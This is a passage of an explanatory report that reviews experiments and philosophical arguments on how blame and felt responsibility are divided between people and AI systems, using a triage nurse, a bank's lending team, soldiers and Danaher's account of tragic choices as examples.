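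Participants gave the AI between 20 and 40 fewer points of blame than a human in the same role. Awad and colleagues had found the same kind of difference with drivers, but in these stories it was larger and appeared in every role. It was largest for following the instruction to hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less able to refuse, whereas a human who robs a bank on a chatbot's instructions could have said no. If so, participants judged the AI more leniently because they took control into account, not merely because they were biased in favour of machines.

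People also judged the user more gently when another person was involved. In another study, the researchers added a developer who had failed to test the system for dangerous behaviour. In the medium-agency story, ratings of the user fell significantly, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants seem to have weighed the developer's role against the user's.

Describing the AI differently had a similar effect. When the researchers split the medium-agency system into a language model that planned the theft and an agentic tool that carried it out, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28. The language model received 70 and the tool 79, close to the undivided AI's 74. The total rose from 123 to 177 because there were now three ratings instead of two. The user's share of the total fell from 40% to 16%, though she had done nothing different. A company might therefore reduce how much its users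 are blamed by describing its product as several cooperating agents. The groups compared were recruited for different studies, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

Carro and Lagnado cite other studies with different results. In two studies of autonomous vehicles, people blamed the humans less than the systems, and in one from healthcare, they blamed both about equally. People asked about a stolen bank balance may also think about intention, which matters less in a car crash. So far, no single rule predicts whether people will blame the person or the machine more.

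### Does monitoring a machine bring more blame?

The moral crumple zone suggests that supervising a machine puts a person's reputation at risk. Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019) compared supervision with other arrangements by rewriting four real cases in which an AI had caused a moral violation. In different versions, a human decided alone, monitored an AI, or received a recommendation from one.

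People who monitored an AI received less blame than people who decided alone or acted on a recommendation, but more than the AI they monitored. Whether a supervisor counts as a crumple zone therefore depends on whether her blame is compared with the machine's or with what she would have received for making the decision herself. If she had very little control, even this reduced blame may be more than she deserves.

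*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), an anonymised conference abstract, describes two experiments with 780 participants on how much it matters whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. In the scenario, an AI triage system gives a patient too low a priority and the patient dies, much as in this report's nurse case. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, a nurse who operates it, the hospital's IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

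In the first experiment, with 260 people, ratings of the nurse were almost the same whether she had to approve each decision or could only step in to stop one. Taking her out of the loop changed them by a very large amount (Cohen's *d* above 1.39, where 0.8 counts as large), presumably because she then had no part in the decision. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed, by a medium to large amount, but ratings of the AI stayed the same.

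Regulators and scholars attach great importance to whether a person is in or on the loop. Participants may have been reasonable to ignore the distinction, since the nurse could have stopped the mistake in either case. Shank's participants, by contrast, blamed people less for monitoring an AI than for acting on its recommendation. The two results may be compatible, because deciding after receiving a recommendation involves more than approving a machine's decision.

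The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the conditions for meaningful human control, which require that the system respond to the right reasons and that someone understand how it works. When the system failed these conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but their ratings of the nurse did not change. Both increases were statistically clear but modest, accounting for about 2% and 3% of the variation in ratings once the other factors are set aside.

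This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a moral crumple zone. Participants noticed that other people had designed or bought a bad system, and they blamed those people more without blaming the nurse any less. They could do this because they rated each party's blame on a separate scale. Whether it was fair depends, as in the earlier case, on what the nurse could see at the time.

An investigator could find that out if the system recorded it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends logging what an operator could see when she approved a decision, as well as the decision itself. For the nurse with forty patients, such a log would show that she saw ranks without reasons and had only moments for each one. That would help anyone trying to judge her fairly, though the patient's family might be just as angry.

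## Does a person working with a machine feel less responsible, or more?

The person who worked with the machine also judges herself, and researchers have made two opposite predictions about how she will do so.

A person working with a machine may feel less responsible than she would alone. People in a crowd are less likely to help in an emergency, partly because each assumes that someone else will. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and a machine that could also have acted might have the same effect as another bystander. She also has a motive to blame the machine, since people tend to credit themselves for successes and blame something else for failures.

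The other prediction is that she will feel more responsible working with a machine than with a colleague. A colleague could have questioned the decision and can answer for it afterwards, but with a machine, only she can answer for it. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) name this effect in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* and report four experiments that support it.

The experiments behind the first prediction mostly measure how much control people felt, or what they thought had caused an outcome. Nyilasy and colleagues instead asked people to divide responsibility between two parties. Someone can feel less in control and still think the result was her fault, so the two sets of findings may conflict less than they seem to.

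### Measuring the sense of agency with time

The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling an outcome by one's own action. *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026) separates this experience from the facts about who did what, and from the judgement of responsibility that a person may base on it. People sometimes feel that they did something they did not do, and sometimes do something without feeling responsible for the outcome.

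Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, but asking whether they caused something is strange when no one else could have done it. So researchers also use an indirect measure based on time. In one version, participants watch a clock hand go round, press a key, and hear a tone 250 milliseconds later. They report where the hand was when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. For comparison, they also press the key without causing a tone, and hear a tone without pressing the key.

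When a keypress causes a tone, people judge the keypress to have happened slightly later than it did, and the tone slightly earlier. Suppose the tone follows the keypress by 250 milliseconds. If someone judges the keypress to be 15 milliseconds later than it was and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, the interval seems to her to last 250 − 15 − 45 = 190 milliseconds. Haggard notes that this shortening was absent when the movement was passive and weaker when people acted under coercion. Researchers therefore treat a shorter judged interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

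Not everyone accepts that perceiving a shorter interval between an action and its result shows that a person feels in control. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) cites studies in which people perceived a shorter interval between two events even though neither was an intentional action. The measure may partly reflect a belief that one event caused the other, whoever was acting.

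### A partner that might act first

Le and colleagues used both measures in an online game. A circle grew on the screen until someone stopped it. Players always lost some points, but they lost the most if no one stopped the circle before it turned red. In some rounds they played alone, and in others with "Bobby", a simple program that could also stop the circle. The researchers introduced Bobby as an artificial partner and showed it as a smiling emoji. After each round, players held down the space bar to reproduce the time between a tone and a change in the circle's colour. They also rated their control on a slider from "No Control" to "Full Control".

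Players reported less control with Bobby than when they played alone, but they judged the interval to be shorter, which suggests a greater sense of control. In a second experiment, Bobby could only watch in some rounds. Dolan (2026) reports in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* that players' sense of agency in those rounds matched their sense of agency when they played alone. Bobby's smiling face on the screen did not reduce their sense of agency unless Bobby could also act.

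Le and colleagues suggest that thinking about what a partner might do makes it harder to decide whether to act, so people feel less in control. They think the shorter intervals help people keep track of which effects were their own.

Lower ratings of control may also be partly accurate. A player who shares the game with Bobby can't be sure she will decide when the circle stops, because Bobby may stop it first, though she is as free to press the key as when she plays alone. Dolan describes the players as feeling less responsible, but they used the slider to rate only their control. If the circle turned red, a player might have felt just as much at fault for having waited as she would have alone.

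There is fairly consistent evidence that people report less control when they work with a partner that can act, but little evidence that an artificial partner reduces it more than a human one. Le and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people reported less control when they shared a similar task with another person or a physical robot, but not with a mechanical pump. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis from the University of East Anglia, found the same fall whether participants thought their partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer.

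Results from the time measure are less consistent. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, 28 people shared a task with another person, a humanoid robot or a servomotor (a small motor with no human features). Their time judgements indicated a sharply lower sense of agency with the servomotor, whereas Bobby had raised it. The tasks and partners differed, so both results may be right, but they don't show a simple effect of machines on this measure.

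### Taking credit and passing on blame

Self-serving attribution is the tendency to explain successes by one's own ability or effort and failures by outside causes. A machine teammate is an easy outside cause to blame, partly because it won't dispute the blame.

Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, tested this with 31 college students who went on a treasure hunt with a phone app. The researchers encouraged them to think of the app as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, each student received a report ranking them either first or 68th out of 74, regardless of their real performance.

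Overall, winners and losers did not differ significantly in how much they attributed to the app or to themselves, though the difference in self-attribution came close (p = 0.06). The less sociable students attributed more to themselves after winning than after losing, but they also attributed less to the app after losing, which is the opposite of blaming it. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its questions were also indirect, since students rated whether the app had "deliberately acted in the given way" and whether they themselves had felt in control of the game, not who was at fault.

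Jia and colleagues suggest that losing a treasure hunt may matter too little for people to need an excuse. Moral wrongdoing might give them a stronger motive to find one. A 2024 paper by Dong and Bocian, cited by Nyilasy and colleagues, reports that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. That would be hard to defend as a view about machines, because who uses a machine doesn't affect whether it can bear responsibility.

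In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) studied 342 students at a Chinese university who worked on 24 reasoning and information problems. A third of them worked alone. The others gave an initial answer, consulted ChatGPT, and then gave a final answer. Before finishing, half of those with ChatGPT also had to give their own reason for the answer, identify which part of the AI's explanation had evidence behind it, and say what would make them reject its recommendation.

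After learning whether they were right, students rated how far the result was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task, each from 1 to 7. Ren averaged ability and effort into an internal score, and AI advice and difficulty into an external one. The index of self-serving attribution is

½ × [(internal − external after correct answers) + (external − internal after wrong answers)].

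Suppose that when a student is right, her internal score averages 5.0 and her external score 4.5, and that when she is wrong, they average 4.5 and 4.8 respectively. Her index is ½ × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.4. The actual average was 0.42 for students who used ChatGPT freely and 0.21 for those who answered the three questions. Both averages are small, since the index could reach 6, but the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

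Ren interprets this as reflection reducing a bias, but the students may partly have been reporting the facts. Those who used ChatGPT freely accepted 62% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 40% in the reflection group. These figures and the groups' overall accuracy imply that about three quarters of the first group's mistakes matched a wrong recommendation, compared with about half of the second group's. Students in the first group therefore had better grounds for naming the AI as a cause when they were wrong. That would not excuse them, since each student chose her own final answer.

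These calculations need caution because some of the published figures are inconsistent. The students who used ChatGPT freely must have given the same final answer as ChatGPT on about 80% of the problems, given their accuracy and how often they accepted wrong advice, but Ren reports 59%.

The experiment suggests that a few questions can change how people explain their mistakes. It can't show that working with an AI makes people more self-serving, because students who worked alone had no AI advice to blame, and Ren rightly did not compare their index with the others'. Students who used ChatGPT freely also tended to underestimate how much they had relied on it, while those who answered the questions underestimated it much less. Someone who doesn't notice a machine's influence may take too much credit for good results or too much blame for bad ones.

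### A legal reviewer who isn't the participant

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 adults read about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. They judged a fictional human reviewer, so although the results look like strong evidence for dilution, they concern how onlookers assign responsibility rather than how responsible people feel themselves.

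Each participant read one of three versions. With low AI involvement, the AI only searched for and organised documents, and the reviewer assessed the evidence. With moderate involvement, the AI recommended a decision and gave its reasons, and the reviewer could inspect the evidence and reject the recommendation. With high involvement, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. "Ownership" means how much the decision seemed to be the reviewer's own.

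| Rating | Low AI involvement | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's ownership of the decision | 5.66 | 4.70 | 3.88 |
| Reviewer's control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's responsibility | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| AI's responsibility | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |

The reviewer's responsibility fell most between the low and moderate versions, even though in the moderate version he could still have examined the evidence and rejected the recommendation. Participants may have thought that failing to correct someone else's mistake is less serious than making the mistake yourself. If so, a company could reduce the blame its staff receive by having a program draft every decision, even if the staff kept full power to change it.

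Liu and Li warn against concluding that the reviewer seemed less responsible because he seemed to have less ownership and control. The three versions of the story directly described how much the reviewer could inspect and change, and the questions about control covered the same things, so high ratings may show only that participants had understood the story. The AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and his chances to intervene also changed together between versions, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

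### Four studies of a bank's lending team

Nyilasy and colleagues found the opposite pattern in stories about a bank. In each story, a person works with either an AI system or a colleague to assess loan applications. An internal investigation later finds that "the team" made a mistake, but participants aren't told which member made it. In some versions the participant imagines being this person, and in others the person is an unnamed employee or someone called Jo.

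Participants then moved a slider to divide responsibility between the two team members. In the table, 0 means the other team member was entirely responsible, 50 means the two were equally responsible, and 100 means the person was entirely responsible.

| Study | Whom participants judged | Mistake | With an AI | With a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
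| 2 (602 people) | An employee | Falsified client information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | An employee | Filing error | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | Themselves | Loans that clients could not afford | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 (601 people) | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
| 4 | Jo | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |

In every comparison, participants assigned more responsibility to the person working with an AI than to the person working with a colleague. The largest difference is about 14 points in Nyilasy and colleagues' summary table, but 13 points when calculated from the averages in their text. The 13-point figure also fits their estimate of the overall effect.

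The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference in the second study. In the fourth, participants were easier on themselves than on Jo, whether the partner was an AI or a colleague. But people passed on less responsibility when the partner was an AI.

### What the slider can show

The meaning of these numbers depends on how the ends of the slider were labeled. The main text's description of Study 1 gives the labels as "I am not responsible" and "I am responsible", which suggests that the slider measured how responsible participants felt. The appendix shows that the ends were "You" and the AI or colleague. The slider therefore measured how participants divided a fixed total, so they could not hold the AI less responsible without holding themselves more responsible.

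Participants could use the slider only to divide responsibility between the two team members. Someone who mainly blamed the bank for its procedures, or the company that built the AI, still had to choose a point between those two. If participants could also have assigned responsibility to the bank or the company, they might have assigned much less to the person.

Here, "more responsible" means more responsible than with a human colleague. Participants who imagined working with an AI did not always give themselves most of the responsibility. Their average was 47.8 in Study 1, not significantly different from an even split, and above half in Studies 3 and 4. With a human colleague, participants gave themselves less than half in all three studies.

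Individual answers can also vary widely around an average near 50. In Study 1, participants disagreed more about how to share responsibility with an AI (standard deviation about 33) than with a colleague (about 24), and some clearly passed most of it to the AI.

The questions also changed between studies. Participants in Study 1 judged only who was more responsible for the outcome. Studies 2 and 3 averaged answers to three questions, including who should receive most of the punishment. It is hard to see how a bank would punish an AI system, so this question probably pushed answers towards the person. That may partly explain why the effect was smallest in Study 1. The punishment question is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because Study 1 found a difference without it.

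### Does the AI seem less free?

Nyilasy and colleagues think that people give the AI less responsibility because they see it as less autonomous. An AI works within limits and goals that people set, while its human teammate can question a result, override it or ask for help. In Study 2, participants used similar sliders to say who had more freedom and independence. They gave the employee about 70 points out of 100 when the partner was an AI, and about 53 when the partner was another employee.

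In the researchers' statistical model, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points, or about 44%, by which an AI partner raised the employee's responsibility. This is consistent with their explanation but does not establish it, because they did not vary the AI's autonomy between participants. Participants also answered the autonomy questions after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen answers that justified their earlier judgments.

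Two other explanations had less support. The first is that participants take the blame because working with an AI makes them doubt their own worth. In Study 3, however, an AI partner did not make them feel significantly more threatened, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The second is that participants think an AI has too little of a mind to be responsible. In Study 4, they did attribute less of a mind to the AI than to a colleague, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

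Nyilasy and colleagues write that participants had no good reason to favour either side, so the right answer would have been an even split. This is questionable, because the philosophers who deny that machines can be morally responsible would give an AI nothing on a scale of moral responsibility. Someone with that view could reasonably put the slider at 100 without thinking the person had done anything wrong. An even split would make more sense if the question were who had probably caused the mistake.

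### Evidence from stories

The researchers shared their data and code but did not preregister the studies (publicly record their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data), so readers can't check whether they chose their measures and tests before seeing the results. The lack of preregistration matters most for Study 1, where the evidence is weakest (p = 0.036). The other three studies found larger differences with much smaller p-values, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But all four studies used the same kind of bank, story and slider, so they can't show that the effect would appear anywhere else.

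Participants also only imagined having made a mistake. None of them had approved a loan, and none risked a job or a reputation by moving the slider towards "You". Taking responsibility in a story may even feel good. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people said, and don't know whether the same people would report an error, apologise or accept a penalty.

### When would people feel more responsible?

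Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each experiment compared. Le and colleagues compared people working with an artificial partner to the same people working alone, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared people who had an AI partner to others who had a human one. Both could be right, because a person might feel most responsible alone, less responsible with an AI, and least responsible with a human partner.

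Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment on sharing money, described earlier, made all three comparisons. Its results support dilution, but not the extra responsibility that Nyilasy and colleagues found when people worked with a machine. However, participants could rate their own responsibility higher without assigning less to the computer.

The studies also differ in how much people knew about the cause. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, each person knew exactly what her own choice had contributed. Once Ren's students knew which of their final answers were wrong, they could compare them with ChatGPT's advice. In the bank stories, participants knew only that the team had made a mistake, so they had to infer who was responsible from the members' roles. People probably expect an employee to check an AI's work, and may assume that an undetected mistake means she didn't. If the investigation had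 found that the AI had misread a payslip in a way no employee could have noticed, participants might well have moved the slider the other way, but none of the four studies tested this.

It also matters how much the person could have changed. In the bank stories, the person and the AI decided together, and nothing suggested that she couldn't reject its assessment. In Liu and Li's story with high AI involvement, the reviewer had little to do beyond confirming the result, and participants held him less responsible. This fits Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation better than it first appears to. If people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to decide, they will assign more to a person with a limited AI assistant and less to a person who only confirms an AI's decision. But people do not always take control into account so carefully. Beckers and colleagues found that drivers can receive nearly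 all the blame for crashes they had almost no chance of avoiding.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, the nurse is dealing with a real death whose cause is uncertain, and she could have done something, but perhaps not enough. The bank studies suggest she may take more of the responsibility because her partner was a program and only she could have gone back to the man. The experiments with Bobby suggest she may have felt less in control during the shift because the program was also acting. She could have felt at the time that the list was largely beyond her control and still feel afterwards that she should have changed it. To find out how common this is, researchers would need to study people doing real work, alone, with a colleague or with a machine. They could ask about control during the work and about responsibility after a mistake, and vary whether people learn who made the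 mistake.

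## What do people do when they can neither accept the blame nor pass it on?

A nurse who thinks a death was only partly her doing still has to face the family and go back to work. She can't fully blame either herself or the program, so she may stop trying to decide who is to blame and instead distance herself from what happened.

Distancing means separating oneself, in thought, speech or conduct, from an outcome, a machine teammate, a role or the people harmed. People often distance themselves while offloading responsibility, but they can also do it without blaming anyone. Saying "These things happen on a busy night" makes the death feel further away without blaming the program.

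| The nurse distances herself from | What she might think | What a colleague might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | His death had little to do with me | She says "the patient was deprioritised" and never reads the incident report |
| The program | It was never my partner | She stops saying "we" about their work and ignores even its good rankings |
| Her role | I only watch the screen | She does the minimum the protocol requires, or asks for a transfer |
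| The people harmed | He was one of forty | She calls him "bed twelve" and avoids his family |

The signs in the last column are inferences from the definition, and each could have another explanation. A nurse may ignore the program because it has proved unreliable, or avoid the family because the hospital's lawyer told her to. She may also distance herself in one way but not another. For example, she might think about the dead man every day but want nothing more to do with the program.

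### Moral disengagement and the moral buffer

The psychologist Albert Bandura tried to explain how people with ordinary moral standards can harm others without feeling bad about it. On his account, people usually hold back because they expect to condemn themselves afterwards. "Moral disengagement" is his term for the ways they switch off this self-condemnation while keeping their standards. People displace responsibility when they treat an authority that told them to act as responsible for what they did. They diffuse it when they spread it over so many people that no one feels much of it. Bandura also described people who play down the harm they do or stop seeing their victims as fully human.

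The nurse could displace responsibility by saying that the protocol required her to follow the ranking, or diffuse it by saying that the developer, the managers and the whole night shift had a part in the death. She could also distance herself from the machine. Bandura's theory explains less about this response, since a nurse who loses faith in the program may become more careful with her patients.

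The theory is also harder to apply to people with little control. It describes how people excuse harm they would otherwise blame themselves for, but "the system decided" may accurately describe what happened. The nurse is right that the program ranked the man too low and that her manager required a countersignature. If she adds that there was nothing she could have done, she is disengaging, because she could have gone back to look at him. Listeners can't tell an evasion from an accurate excuse until they know how much control she had.

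Bandura's theory starts with the person, but a machine's design may also distance people from their actions. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings considered mainly military software that helps people make decisions that could injure or kill. She warned designers that the interface may act as a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves ethically from what they do. She thought the danger was greater when users see the interface as a legitimate authority.

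The two theories suggest different remedies. If the nurse is displacing responsibility onto the protocol, the hospital could make clear that she may depart from it. If the problem is that the screen shows her forty ranks and no patients, the hospital could change the display.

In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) denies that AI creates gaps in blame and uses the moral buffer to explain a different gap. He worries that people will not experience what an AI system does as their own doing, and so will not feel obliged to explain it. They may then also fail to see that, given their role, others can reasonably resent them for it. His argument shows why distancing matters even when the person is blameless. The dead man's family may need to hear from the nurse what happened that night, whether or not she did anything wrong. But her duty to tell them can't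 depend on whether the death feels like her doing, because then she could escape the duty by distancing herself.

### Showing people the consequences

If one interface can create distance, another should be able to reduce it. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) describes a relevant experiment, although it was not designed to test the moral buffer. In it, 72 people supervised simulated firefighting robots that searched burning offices for victims. Some of the decisions were morally difficult, such as whether to send firefighters into a dangerously hot building to rescue an injured person.

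The robot estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6, and handed the decision to the human if the estimate was above a threshold. The researchers had derived the estimates from a survey of 54 people. For a rescue in a building that is too hot, with the victim far from the fire, the formula is

moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × (minutes until the building may collapse).

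With 40 minutes left, the estimate is 6.47 − 2 = 4.47. Each participant worked with two robots. The less autonomous one handed over decisions with an estimate above 3.5, so it would leave this one to the human. The more autonomous one handed over only those above 5, so it would make this one itself. With 20 minutes left, the estimate is 5.47, and both would hand the decision over. Participants could always overrule the robot about who should decide.

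All participants saw the robot's estimate. One group also saw how much each factor had contributed to it, and another saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences overruled the robots more often, mainly by making decisions themselves. The effect was small (Cramér's *V* of 0.086, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). In interviews about their choices, some participants said such decisions belonged with a human.

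Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people take on greater moral responsibility when a machine explains the consequences. However, their data show who made the decision, which is slightly different from who felt responsible. A person may take a decision back from the robot because she feels responsible for the victim or because she thinks she will choose better. Still, people who wanted distance would presumably have left the decision with the robot, so the result fits the idea that a screen that hides consequences makes distance easier.

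Participants also trusted the less autonomous robot more in moral matters, though they did not think it significantly more competent. Only 38 of the 72 noticed any difference between the robots, even though one left about 71% of decisions to the human and the other only 19%. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the other and 5 had no preference. Many people had apparently lost control of most of the moral decisions without realising it, and people in that position have no reason to distance themselves until something goes wrong.

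### Blaming a machine of higher rank

Cummings's worry about authority suggests that people might shift more responsibility to a machine that seems to outrank them. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, Gall and Stanton (2024) tested a similar idea with 31 people playing an air-traffic game. Players guided aircraft past enemy fire while an artificial teammate suggested routes, which they could accept, reject or ignore. Every player had a military rank of two stars, while the teammate had one, two or three stars and looked like either a person or a machine. All the teammates made mistakes at the same rate.

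After each round, players rated from 1 to 7 how much their teammate was to blame for the team's errors and problems. They blamed the three-star human-like teammate 0.62 points more than the one-star one, and 0.92 points more in difficult rounds. Rank made little difference when the teammate looked like a machine. One player explained, "Expected more from 3-star agents". Another blamed a low-ranking teammate least because "I had to take the lead due to my ranking".

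These comments sound like displacement of responsibility to a superior, but the evidence is weak. The players did not see the three-star teammates as more of a leader than the others (3.89 against 3.80 out of 7 for the human-like ones), so it is unclear whether the stars gave them authority. The players were also more likely to accept suggestions from one-star teammates than from three-star ones, which would be odd if they respected the three-star teammates more.

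Gall and Stanton write that people accepted more blame when they worked with low-ranking, human-like teammates, but both of their questions were only about the teammate's blame. A player who blamed her teammate less may have blamed herself more, or may have thought no one was at fault. They also describe earlier experiments in which people took more responsibility for failures when a robot was their subordinate or equal, and put more of it on the robot when it was their supervisor. If that pattern holds, a hospital that introduces its program as a senior consultant makes it easier for nurses to say they were following orders.

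### Soldiers who witness harm or absorb the blame

Some people cannot distance themselves from the blame. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) examines who is responsible when teams of soldiers and AI systems harm civilians. Armies tend to blame such incidents on a few "bad apples" who killed civilians deliberately, or on "mad apples" who could no longer make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whose institution has put them in a position where they can't act on their own moral judgement. Others may unfairly blame them afterwards, or they may blame themselves.

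The political scientist Neta Crawford distinguishes three kinds of unintended civilian deaths in war. Some are genuine accidents. Others are systemic, meaning they result from an army's rules, procedures and training. Commanders foresee the third kind and accept them as a military necessity. Crawford thinks armies often mistake systemic deaths for accidents, so they never change the procedures that lead to them. An AI system that helps to choose targets could repeat such a procedure thousands of times, with a different operator approving the result each time.

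Devitt describes two ways such an operator can suffer moral injury, the psychological harm soldiers experience when they feel their conduct in war has compromised them ethically. An "extreme moral witness" sees the people she targets so closely that she feels connected to them, and harming them conflicts with her beliefs. Having to supervise a weapon can cause this, because she must keep watching to protect civilians. Other operators end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, perhaps because they had to decide too fast, had the wrong information, or were slow to intervene in a system that had always worked.

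One of Devitt's examples is the American bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, with penalties ranging from retraining to removal from command. Devitt objects that no one at a higher level took responsibility for the systems of people and technology that had led to the attack. The punishments reached beyond the aircrew to a general, but punishing a general is different from changing a procedure.

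Devitt cites a 2019 air force study in which 6.15% of remote pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, and other research in which drone crews had more psychiatric symptoms than the crews of ordinary aircraft. Fighting at a physical distance evidently does not guarantee moral distance. But most remote pilots do their job without such psychological harm, post-traumatic stress is not the same as moral injury, and Devitt gives no figures for soldiers who work with AI.

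Devitt places these reactions on a single scale, from the morally disengaged operator, who feels too little responsibility, to the operator with moral injury, who feels more than is reasonable for someone with her part in a large system. The ideal lies in between. The scale is useful, but it leaves out some cases. Devitt also says that soldiers can suffer moral injury because they feel their army has let them down, and such a soldier need not overestimate her own responsibility. Someone may also feel crushing guilt but seem detached to others because she copes by avoiding everything that reminds her of the harm.

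Devitt suggests that AI could protect operators by limiting how much disturbing footage each of them sees, or by sharing it among a team. Operators who see less harm may suffer less, but they may also leave more decisions to the machine, because participants in the study by Verhagen and colleagues took more decisions back when they saw the consequences. Devitt leaves it to each country to decide how fully its soldiers should experience the harm they do, but considers it negligent to build the systems without deciding this.

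### Trusting the machine too much, or working around it

An operator in this position is still on duty and will soon get another recommendation from the machine. Devitt suggests that "cooked" operators may try to relieve the strain by trusting the automation too much, perhaps giving up their sense of responsibility along with the decision. Or they may deliberately work around the system to regain control and a better view of what is happening. Devitt gives no data on how often either happens.

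How much blame the nurse deserves later would depend on which way she reacts. Suppose that after the man's death she decides to follow the ranking without question. She may feel better, since she no longer treats a bad rank as her concern. But she has given up the little control she had left, just after learning that the program can be badly wrong. If another patient dies because she looked only at the list, her blame for that death traces back to this decision.

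Suppose instead that she keeps her own paper list and asks a friend to countersign whatever she changes. She regains some control and may catch the program's next mistake. She also takes on more responsibility, because she now partly decides the order of the patients. If she overrules the program when it was right, she will find it hard to share the blame, and the hospital can also say that she broke its rules. An employer who wants staff to catch a machine's errors should therefore give them an authorised way to disagree with it, so they don't have to choose between trusting it blindly and keeping a secret list.

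Devitt also suspects that operators feel more responsible when they distrust automation and less when they defer to it. That is plausible, but feeling responsible could also make operators slower to trust automation. A nurse who already feels responsible for her patients, for example, has more reason to check a ranking before she trusts it.

### Handing over a tragic choice

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) argues that it is sometimes better to let a machine decide and accept that no one will be responsible for the result. On this view, distancing can be a reasonable choice, though so far it has looked like a symptom of bad design or a way to avoid an uncomfortable truth.

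Danaher's argument concerns tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and a person has to sacrifice one of them whatever she does. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two patients. Danaher thinks the conflict remains even if we say that she has no duty to do the impossible and save both, or that the right choice is whichever saves more years of healthy life. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. If you believe that you married on a Friday and a calendar shows that the date was a Saturday, you drop the first belief. But if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and choose Aruba, you may go on wishing that you had seen New York. Similarly, the doctor still feels that she owed something to the patient she did not save.

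Danaher gives two reasons why such conflicts are common. Values such as freedom and security have no shared unit for trading them off, and no person can replace another. He adds that his argument may hold even if both claims are false, because people who are merely unsure how to weigh their obligations will still wonder afterwards whether they chose rightly.

He describes three ways of coping, each with advantages and drawbacks:

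| Strategy | What the doctor does | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusionism | She tells herself there was no real conflict | She avoids distress and can keep working | She ignores the truth, and the illusion may collapse |
| Delegation | She lets someone or something else choose | Someone better able to bear the burden takes it | Her moral judgement may weaken, and the delegate may suffer |
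| Responsibilisation | She chooses and accepts responsibility | She develops her moral judgement and faces the facts | She may take on too much guilt, or become a scapegoat |

When people delegate to other people, they often only pass on the suffering. Social media companies employ moderators to look at violent and abusive material so that users don't have to, and some moderators find the work traumatic. Machines do not suffer at present, so delegating to them could bring the same benefits with less suffering. In Danaher's view, people get this benefit only if they accept the responsibility gap that follows. If we let a machine choose between two patients and then look for a person to hold responsible, that person will carry the burden after all. Much of the benefit comes before the choice is made, when people no longer expect the doctor to make it.

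The argument has limits, most of which Danaher states himself. It applies only to tragic choices, and only if the machine is reliable and takes the competing values into account. It would not apply to a machine that could suffer. People who delegate too often may also lose the ability to make moral decisions.

These limits exclude the death in the emergency department, where the program made a mistake by ranking a very ill man too low. It did not have to choose between two equally urgent patients. Danaher's argument could support letting a program decide which of two equally ill patients gets the last bed, but it gives the hospital no reason to accept that no one answers for a wrong ranking.

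### Objections to delegating tragic choices

One of the objections Danaher answers is that people could draw lots, as shipwrecked sailors have done, if the aim is only to spare them a terrible choice. He accepts this when the claims on each side are equal. But a health service that divides its budget among hospitals has to weigh many unequal claims, and a lottery would ignore the differences.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate keep all their responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine allocate resources and something goes wrong, he holds them as responsible as if they had made the allocation themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate is separate from the tragic choice of how to allocate the resources, and that managers can be fully justified in delegating. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field, for example, are not responsible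 for where she draws the line. Danaher also argues that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice.

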